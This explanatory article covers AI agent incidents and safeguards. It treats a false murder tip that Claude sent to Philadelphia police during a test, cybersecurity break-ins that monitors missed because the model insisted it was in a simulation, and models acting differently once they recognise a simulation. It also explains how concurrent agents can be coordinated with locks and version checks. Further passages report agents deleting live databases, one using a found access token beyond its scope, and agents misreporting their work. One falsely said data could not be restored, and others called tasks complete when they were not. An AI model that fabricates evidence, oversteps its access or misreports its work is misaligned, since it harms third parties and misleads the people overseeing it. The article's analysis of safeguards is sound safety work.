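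Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, describes a program that blocks a model when it tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly gains internet access. Other monitors searched transcripts for similar escapes. The Philadelphia test had internet access by design, so submitting a form there was not the kind of escape this monitoring was meant to detect.

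A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can repeat the model's mistake. Anthropic found that some of its newer monitors would have missed the break-in by Claude Mythos 5 because the model kept stating that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to conclude that nobody was at risk.

The police had little chance of noticing. Their form accepted anonymous tips, so the blank fields were not unusual. The email announcing the tip went to a spam folder and nobody read it, according to UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip*, which relays an Ars Technica report. Officials did not explain why the filter had caught it. The filter kept investigators from seeing the false tip, but also from learning that someone's AI agent was inventing evidence. If the agent had signed its requests, a site that checked signatures could have identified the developer.

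### Why a lack of complaints proves little

The Philadelphia police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), so they could not have complained earlier. An affected organisation complains only if it notices the action, traces it to the right company and takes the trouble to report it:

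chance of a complaint = chance of noticing × chance of tracing × chance of reporting

Suppose these chances are 10%, 10% and 50%. One incident in 200 then leads to a complaint, and after 100 incidents there is a 61% chance that the company has received no complaints. If the company first thought that 100 incidents and no incidents were equally likely, hearing none should lower the probability it gives to 100 incidents only from 50% to 38%.

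Transcripts are much better evidence. A review that catches 5% of incidents has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one of the 100. But reviewers have to search the transcripts that contain the incidents and know what kind of behavior to look for. Anthropic published the results of its largest search on 9 September and discovered the tip 19 days later, probably because it had begun looking for milder cases by then. Mint reports that an AI expert cited by Reuters suspects leading companies have had other incidents that they have not detected or disclosed.

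People who cannot detect an agent's mistakes depend on its developer to tell them. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the Trump administration announced on 9 October that AI companies must notify affected parties and address such incidents. PJ Media notes that officials did not specify a penalty for failing to report. A duty to notify also begins only once a company knows about an incident. In Philadelphia, it could have shortened the nine days after discovery, but only an earlier search or better monitoring could have shortened the 72 days before discovery.

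### Instructions and access

Instructions failed in several ways in the form cases. In Philadelphia, they were incomplete. In a separate test, Anthropic told Haiku 4.5 to fill in forms but stop before the final submission. The model submitted several anyway because it expected another confirmation page. The unreleased model was given a practice form but looked for the real one when the practice form was unavailable.

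Better-worded instructions might have prevented the Philadelphia tip. They would have helped less with the confirmation pages, where the model already had the right instruction but misjudged what a button would do.

According to ITmedia, Anthropic runs its test tasks hundreds or thousands of times, so even rare misjudgements add up. If a model wrongly submits a form once in 1,000 runs, a company that runs 50 tasks 1,000 times each should expect 50 unwanted submissions.

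Removing live access prevents these submissions no matter how badly the model misjudges a page, and it doesn't rely on anyone at the other end noticing them. Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. It had previously suspended access only for cybersecurity tests and some others it considered high-risk. Anthropic announced no change to web access in its customer products, so the suspension doesn't prevent mistakes by customers' agents on live sites.

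Internet access also has to actually be off. In all four cybersecurity break-ins, Claude's prompt included a statement that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The false statement may have made things worse by giving the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic believes the break-ins would not have happened if the test systems had been isolated as intended.

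A developer could instead let an agent read live pages and use a filter outside the model to block submissions. Such a filter would have blocked the false tip. But on some sites an ordinary page request can change something, as when opening a link cancels a booking. An agent can also break a site's rules just by reading, as Claude did when it reached data that a state agency charged for.

Anthropic has also built tools to detect and block the behaviours it found. In its tests, they stopped every reported case, which is encouraging but limited evidence because the company already knew what those cases looked like. Anthropic is also fixing or removing training exercises that reward a model for getting round restrictions. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the company accepts that training alone may not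 be enough and also wants restricted access and continuous monitoring.

### What copies of websites can test

A developer can test agents on copies of websites instead of live ones. On a copy of a police tip page, testers can count how often an agent submits an invented sighting, then reword its instructions and try again, without misleading investigators. They can also remove the confirmation page to see whether the agent still stops before submitting.

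Even a perfect copy gives limited assurance about rare errors. If an agent makes no unwanted submission in n independent runs, testers can be 95% confident only that

true error rate < about 3 ÷ n

After 1,000 runs with no unwanted submissions, the rate of such submissions could still be almost three in 1,000. At that rate, agents doing a million similar tasks would make about 3,000 unwanted submissions.

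Copies also leave out pages that nobody thought to copy. Anthropic's test reached the murder page because it selected pages at random, whereas someone choosing sites to copy would probably start with shops and booking forms. Testers could keep the variety by saving random pages for offline use, but a saved page does not show how the real site responds to a click. Haiku 4.5 misjudged that response when it expected another confirmation page.

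A model may also behave differently if it can tell that a site is a copy. In a simulation Anthropic based on the Mythos 5 break-in, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing to do so in about 30%, but only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better on a system they recognised as real, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to live systems.

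Models do not always recognise that a system is real. In one of the break-ins, an internal research model spent a long time testing its connection and decided that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It stopped attacking when it realised its mistake, but in most of Anthropic's reruns from points in the same transcript, it continued attacking. An agent would be safer if it treated every site as real, even if some are copies.

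Testing offline also has a commercial drawback. Developers compare their models on public tests of web search, which normally run on the live internet. Anthropic has dropped some public tests and moved others offline, so its models may be harder to compare with competitors'.

### How much of the low impact was luck

Anthropic's view that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" fits what is known. No investigator read the tip, the police found no sign of a breach, and the State Department processed none of the visa applications. To Anthropic's knowledge, no customer data was involved. The earlier break-ins did far more damage. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records.

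The tip might have done little harm even without the spam filter. It did not describe anyone, and the police say that a person normally reviews tips before passing them on. That review is a deliberate safeguard, so luck alone does not explain the outcome.

But the safeguards belonged to the police, and Anthropic had not arranged for them to catch its model's mistakes. ICAO requires separation between aircraft to be safe enough without counting on collision avoidance. By the same standard, Anthropic should judge its test as if the police had no filter and no reviewer. Homicide investigators would then have received a false sighting at a named street. The police similarly said that their safeguards limited the impact but did not make the fabrication less serious.

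Luck also determined which page the model reached. The same behaviour on a form for reporting a gas leak or a child in danger could have sent an emergency crew to someone's home. A few harmless outcomes are weak evidence that such risks are low. If one false report in 50 causes serious harm, 20 false reports still have about a 67% chance of causing none.

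## AI agents editing the same files and databases

Agents can also do damage inside the organisation that runs them. Many companies now run several AI agents at once on the same code, documents and databases that their employees are working on. Normally, none of them sees what the others are doing. They can interfere with each other even when they work at different times, because an agent can act on something it read an hour ago without knowing that someone has since changed it.

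Every change to shared data passes through the database or file system that holds it, whereas no single system controls all movement on a pavement or in the sky. The database or file system can therefore block many conflicts that neither party can detect.

### The lost update

A shop has 10 kettles in stock, and two agents handle its orders. Both read the stock record before either changes it.

| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Stock on record |
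|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 10 | | 10 |
| 2 | | Reads 10 | 10 |
| 3 | Sells 3, writes 7 | | 7 |
| 4 | | Sells 4, writes 6 | 6 |

The shop has sold seven kettles, so the record should show 3, but it shows 6. The shop may now sell three kettles that it does not have. Both agents subtracted correctly, and neither received an error message.

Database engineers call it a lost update when one party reads an item, another updates it, and the first then writes a new value based on its earlier reading (Berenson et al., 1995, *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels*). The problem is decades old, but software for building AI agents often leaves it unsolved. According to *S-Bus* (2026), the toolkits LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen have no rules about which agent may write to shared text.

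### Locks

A lock makes one agent wait until the other has finished with the record:

1. Agent A asks the store for a lock on the stock record and gets it.
2. Agent B asks for the same lock and has to wait.
3. A reads 10, sells 3, writes 7 and releases the lock.
4. B gets the lock, reads 7, sells 4 and writes 3.

Data stores usually offer two kinds of lock. Any number of agents can hold a read lock on the same record, but a write lock excludes all other agents. If two agents take read locks on the same record and then both request a write lock, each waits for the other to release its read lock. The store has to break this deadlock by cancelling one agent's work. In this example, both agents could avoid the deadlock by requesting a write lock at the start.

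When a task touches several records, the agent also must not take a new lock after releasing one. If every agent follows this rule and locks everything it reads or writes, the result is the same as if the tasks had run one at a time in some order.

### Version checks

Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, proposed doing without locks where conflicts are rare. A program reads freely and makes its changes on private copies. When it finishes, the database checks whether another program has changed any of the data it read since it read them. If not, the database applies the changes to the shared data. Otherwise, the program starts again.

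A simple way to make this check is to give each record a version number that rises with every change:

1. A and B both read 10, at version 1.
2. A asks the store to write 7, provided the record is still at version 1. It is, so the store writes 7 and moves the record to version 2.
3. B asks to write 6 on the same condition. The record is now at version 2, so the store rejects the change.
4. B reads 7, at version 2, and asks to write 3. The store accepts.

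The store must compare the version and write the new value in one indivisible step, or another change could happen between the two. A program that keeps failing the check could also restart forever. Kung and Robinson propose letting such a program run once with all other programs locked out.

With either method, B has to wait or learns that the record has changed, but it never finds out that A exists. The store can refuse a change, whereas an air traffic controller, who also tracks both parties, can only tell a pilot to turn. Both methods work only if every change goes through the check. If an employee edits the record with a tool that ignores version numbers, updates can get lost again.

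### Working copies and undo

Programmers often give each agent its own copy of the code and merge the copies at the end with a program such as Git. Git compares each copy with the original, combines changes to separate parts of a file, and stops for a decision when both copies have changed the same line. It would stop if a stock record started at 10 and one agent changed it to 7 after selling 3 items, while another changed it to 6 after selling 4. To merge these into 3, a person or program has to know that the number is a count and that both sales must be subtracted from 10.

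Agents can each edit their own copy of a set of files and merge the changes afterwards. This works less well for live systems, because nobody can copy and later merge a running service with all its customers.

Another remedy is to make changes reversible. A database can group several changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If an agent fails halfway, the database cancels all the changes in the group.

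Undoing a change is harder once others have made further changes to the same data. Suppose A sells 3 of the 10 items in stock, B then sells 4, and the database correctly shows 3 left. If A's customer cancels, restoring the value from before A's sale would set the stock to 10 and erase B's sale as well. The right correction is to add 3 to the current value, which gives 6.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prepares to undo each change before making it. Each of the agents' tools has one part that saves whatever an undo would need, one that makes the change, and one that reverses it. The saving has to come first because a command that deletes a database also destroys the information needed to rebuild it.

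### How often agents overlap

If two agents each change 10 of 1,000 files at random,

chance that they share no file = (990 ÷ 1,000) × (989 ÷ 999) × … × (981 ÷ 991) = 0.904

Two agents share at least one file about 9.6% of the time. Ten agents make 45 pairs, so about four pairs overlap on average, and there is a 99% chance that at least one pair does.

Real changes are concentrated in certain files, because most projects have some central files that many tasks touch. If 50 of the 1,000 files are central and each agent makes half its changes there, two agents edit at least one file in common about 44% of the time. With ten agents, about 20 of the 45 pairs overlap.

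An agent also depends on files that it reads but does not change. If it reads 100 of 1,000 files, another agent's 10 random changes will affect at least one of those 100 about 65% of the time. Kung and Robinson considered much smaller tasks. They calculated that adding one entry to a large database index had a less than 0.07% chance of forcing another addition to restart.

### The cost of waiting and starting again

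A database transaction often takes milliseconds, while an AI agent may work for minutes or hours. If ten agents need the same record at once and each locks it for ten minutes, the last one waits an hour and a half. With version checks, no agent waits, but one that fails the check may have to repeat all its work.

Lyu and colleagues measured these problems on ten workloads in which agents competed for the same data. With no coordination, only 13% of trials passed. Locks caused 0.81 deadlocks per trial and made the agents just 4% faster than working one at a time. Version checks caused 0.95 restarts per trial, made the agents 7% slower than working one at a time, and used 83% more tokens (the units of text a language model processes). Both methods would do better where agents seldom use the same data.

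CoAgent ranks agents by priority before they start. If an agent changes something that a lower-priority agent has already read, the system notifies that second agent, which decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected steps. Compared with running the agents one at a time, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast, used 15% more tokens, and had accuracy within 5%. It relies on agents judging the notices correctly, but even an inexpensive model misjudged their relevance in only 5% of trials.

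A data store that prevents conflicts can still lose work. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports 900 sessions with an older model, GPT-4o. In one workload, an agent edited a text and another reviewed it. With either locks or a form of version check, the system dropped blocked changes, so it lost the reviewer's change in every session. Designers therefore need to queue blocked changes or have the agent retry.

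For simple records, the easiest solution is to have the database make the change in one step. Instead of reading the stock count and writing a new total, an agent can send the database the instruction "subtract 4 if at least 4 remain". The database can do this in milliseconds, so no agent has to hold a lock while a language model works.

### Conflicts that the checks miss

Some version checks detect a conflict only when two programs change the same item. Berenson and colleagues give the example of a list of tasks that must not exceed eight hours in total. Two programs each find seven hours on the list and add a one-hour task, bringing the total to nine. The check finds no conflict because the programs added different entries. Checking everything each program read would catch this but cause more restarts.

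Changes to program code can merge cleanly and still be incompatible. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example in which one agent speeds up a shop's software by keeping a temporary copy of each price. The agent also alters the existing update command so that changing a price clears the copy. Meanwhile, another agent adds a command that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. Each change works alone, and Git merges them without reporting a conflict. But when the new command cuts a price from 100 to 80, the copy isn't cleared, so the shop still shows 100.

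An agent can also act on an assumption that has stopped being true. Lyu and colleagues recorded a case on a live cluster, a group of computers that runs an organisation's services. A faulty update had left several services on a bad version. One agent listed the affected services and began to repair them. Before it reached a service called "geo", another agent read geo's current version and created a trial copy from it. The first agent then repaired geo but not the copy, which was not on its list. Both agents reported success, but the copy still ran the bad version and was ready to serve customers at the next release.

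The result would have been fine if the agents had worked one after the other, in either order. The mistake came from what they had read. The two agents never changed the same thing, so giving each its own area to change, as navies do with submarines, would not have helped.

Rejecting a change in the store does not undo actions an agent has already taken outside it. If B emails a customer to confirm a sale and the store then rejects the change, B can correct the record but cannot unsend the email. An agent should send such messages only after the store has accepted the change. CoAgent similarly holds back emails and payments until every agent ranked earlier has finished.

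### Experiments with coding agents

Agents might avoid some of these conflicts by talking to each other. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested this with 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source projects. In each task, two agents added different features to the same code. The features were compatible but usually required changes to overlapping code. Each agent worked in its own copy and could message its partner at any time, but could not see its partner's copy. The researchers then merged the copies and ran the tests for both features.

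Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that built both features. Messages took up as much as a fifth of the agents' steps and reduced merge conflicts, but made no significant difference to overall success. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still write incompatible code. In one case, two agents divided up the lines but never discussed what values their code should use.

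The researchers also read 50 failed attempts in detail. In 42% of them, an agent had received its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In another 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and the remaining 26% failed because of poor communication, such as unanswered questions.

In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. It would have fallen further, to 32% with three and 10% with four, if every pair of agents had to succeed independently. The tasks came from only three sets and were easier than average.

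These models date from 2025, and newer ones may cooperate better, but no model can adapt to a change it doesn't know about. Xia and colleagues tested this problem separately. They counted a failure only if a test passed with each change alone and failed with both together. They took 12 functions from Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. A script changed each function, for example by renaming it, while an agent running GPT-5.5 wrote code that relied on the old form. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs (97%). When the agent received an accurate description of the change, the combined code avoided the failure in 89 of 108 runs (82%).

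Both experiments allowed messages, but their results were very different. In CooperBench, the agents wrote their own messages while working, and many were vague, late or wrong. Xia and colleagues generated messages automatically from the finished change. Having the system report what has changed may therefore help more than asking agents to keep each other informed.

The researchers designed the tasks to cause such failures, so the 97% figure does not measure how often they happen in normal work. When the researchers ran agents on 417 pairs of real past changes to Django, they found only one failure of this kind in 834 runs. That rate is probably too low, because people had reviewed the original changes and may already have made them compatible, and because the researchers had excluded pairs that did not merge cleanly.

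Their first count of failures in these pairs was too high. They had tested each change only against its own tests, but had tested the combined code against both sets. So when one change broke the other task's tests by itself, they counted it as a conflict between the two changes.

### The Replit deletion

Locks and version checks do not stop an agent from deleting data if it has permission and nobody else is changing that data. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

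According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands after its database queries returned no results. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated it eleven times in capital letters. But Replit used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin had assumed were separate, so the agent could reach the live records regardless of its instructions.

The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it manually (Fortune, 2025). An agent's account of its own work needs to be checked against the system itself. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week trial in which agents several times reported a task as complete when the state of the system did not match their reports.

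Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced several safeguards within days.

| Safeguard | What it would have changed |
|---|---|
| Separate development and live databases | The agent would not have had access to the live data by default |
| Easier restoring of earlier versions | Lemkin could have recovered the data faster |
| Agent access to Replit's own documentation | The agent would have been more likely to describe the recovery options correctly |
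| A planning-only mode | Lemkin could have kept consulting the agent during the freeze without risking changes |

Separating the databases matters most because it does not depend on the agent following instructions. SaaStr notes that planning mode still does not enforce a true freeze.

Replit now gives each published app its own live database. Customers can restore that database to any point in the past 7 or 28 days, depending on their plan, according to Replit's *Data recovery*. But restoring a whole database also removes the good changes made after that point. A shop that takes 50 orders an hour and restores its database to six hours earlier loses 300 orders unless it has another record of them.

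### Permissions, delays and human approval

Separate databases help only if the agent has no other way to reach the live one. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The deletion left some rental companies unable to find customers' bookings, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

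Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes an agent that ran into a credentials problem while working in a test environment. It found an access token on the user's computer and used it to delete the live data at Railway, the company's cloud host. The token gave access to everything in the account. Techzine reported that some data could not be fully recovered, but Railway's Abdelwahab wrote, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that Railway had restored all of it.

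Railway already offered tokens limited to a single project, but Abdelwahab concedes that its setup process did not make the right choice obvious. Narrow permissions take time to set up, and an agent that lacks a permission it needs must stop and ask. They also fail if the agent can access a broader token.

Limiting agents to prepared tools does not have to slow them down. Lyu and colleagues tested agents on a system that offered only a general command line, where they completed 45 of 71 tasks. With a library of 25 purpose-built tools, which the system created as it ran, the agents completed 63 tasks in 80% of the time.

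Railway delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but deletions made by programs took effect immediately. After the incident, Railway applied the delay to both. The delay requires little more than two extra days of storage. It works well for a missing database, which people notice quickly, but less well for a few wrong records that nobody checks for a month.

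Human approval takes more staff time. If ten agents each make 30 changes an hour and a person takes a minute to check each change, the company needs five people checking full time. If 2% of the changes are irreversible, checking only those takes six minutes an hour. Railway also lets customers collect changes in a list and review them together before any take effect.

An approval can go out of date before the change is applied. Suppose a manager approves changing the stock record from 10 kettles to 7, but another agent sells four kettles before the database applies the change. The approved total is now wrong, although it was right when the manager checked it. The approval should therefore specify the version of the record that the manager saw, so that the database can reject the change and send it back for another review.
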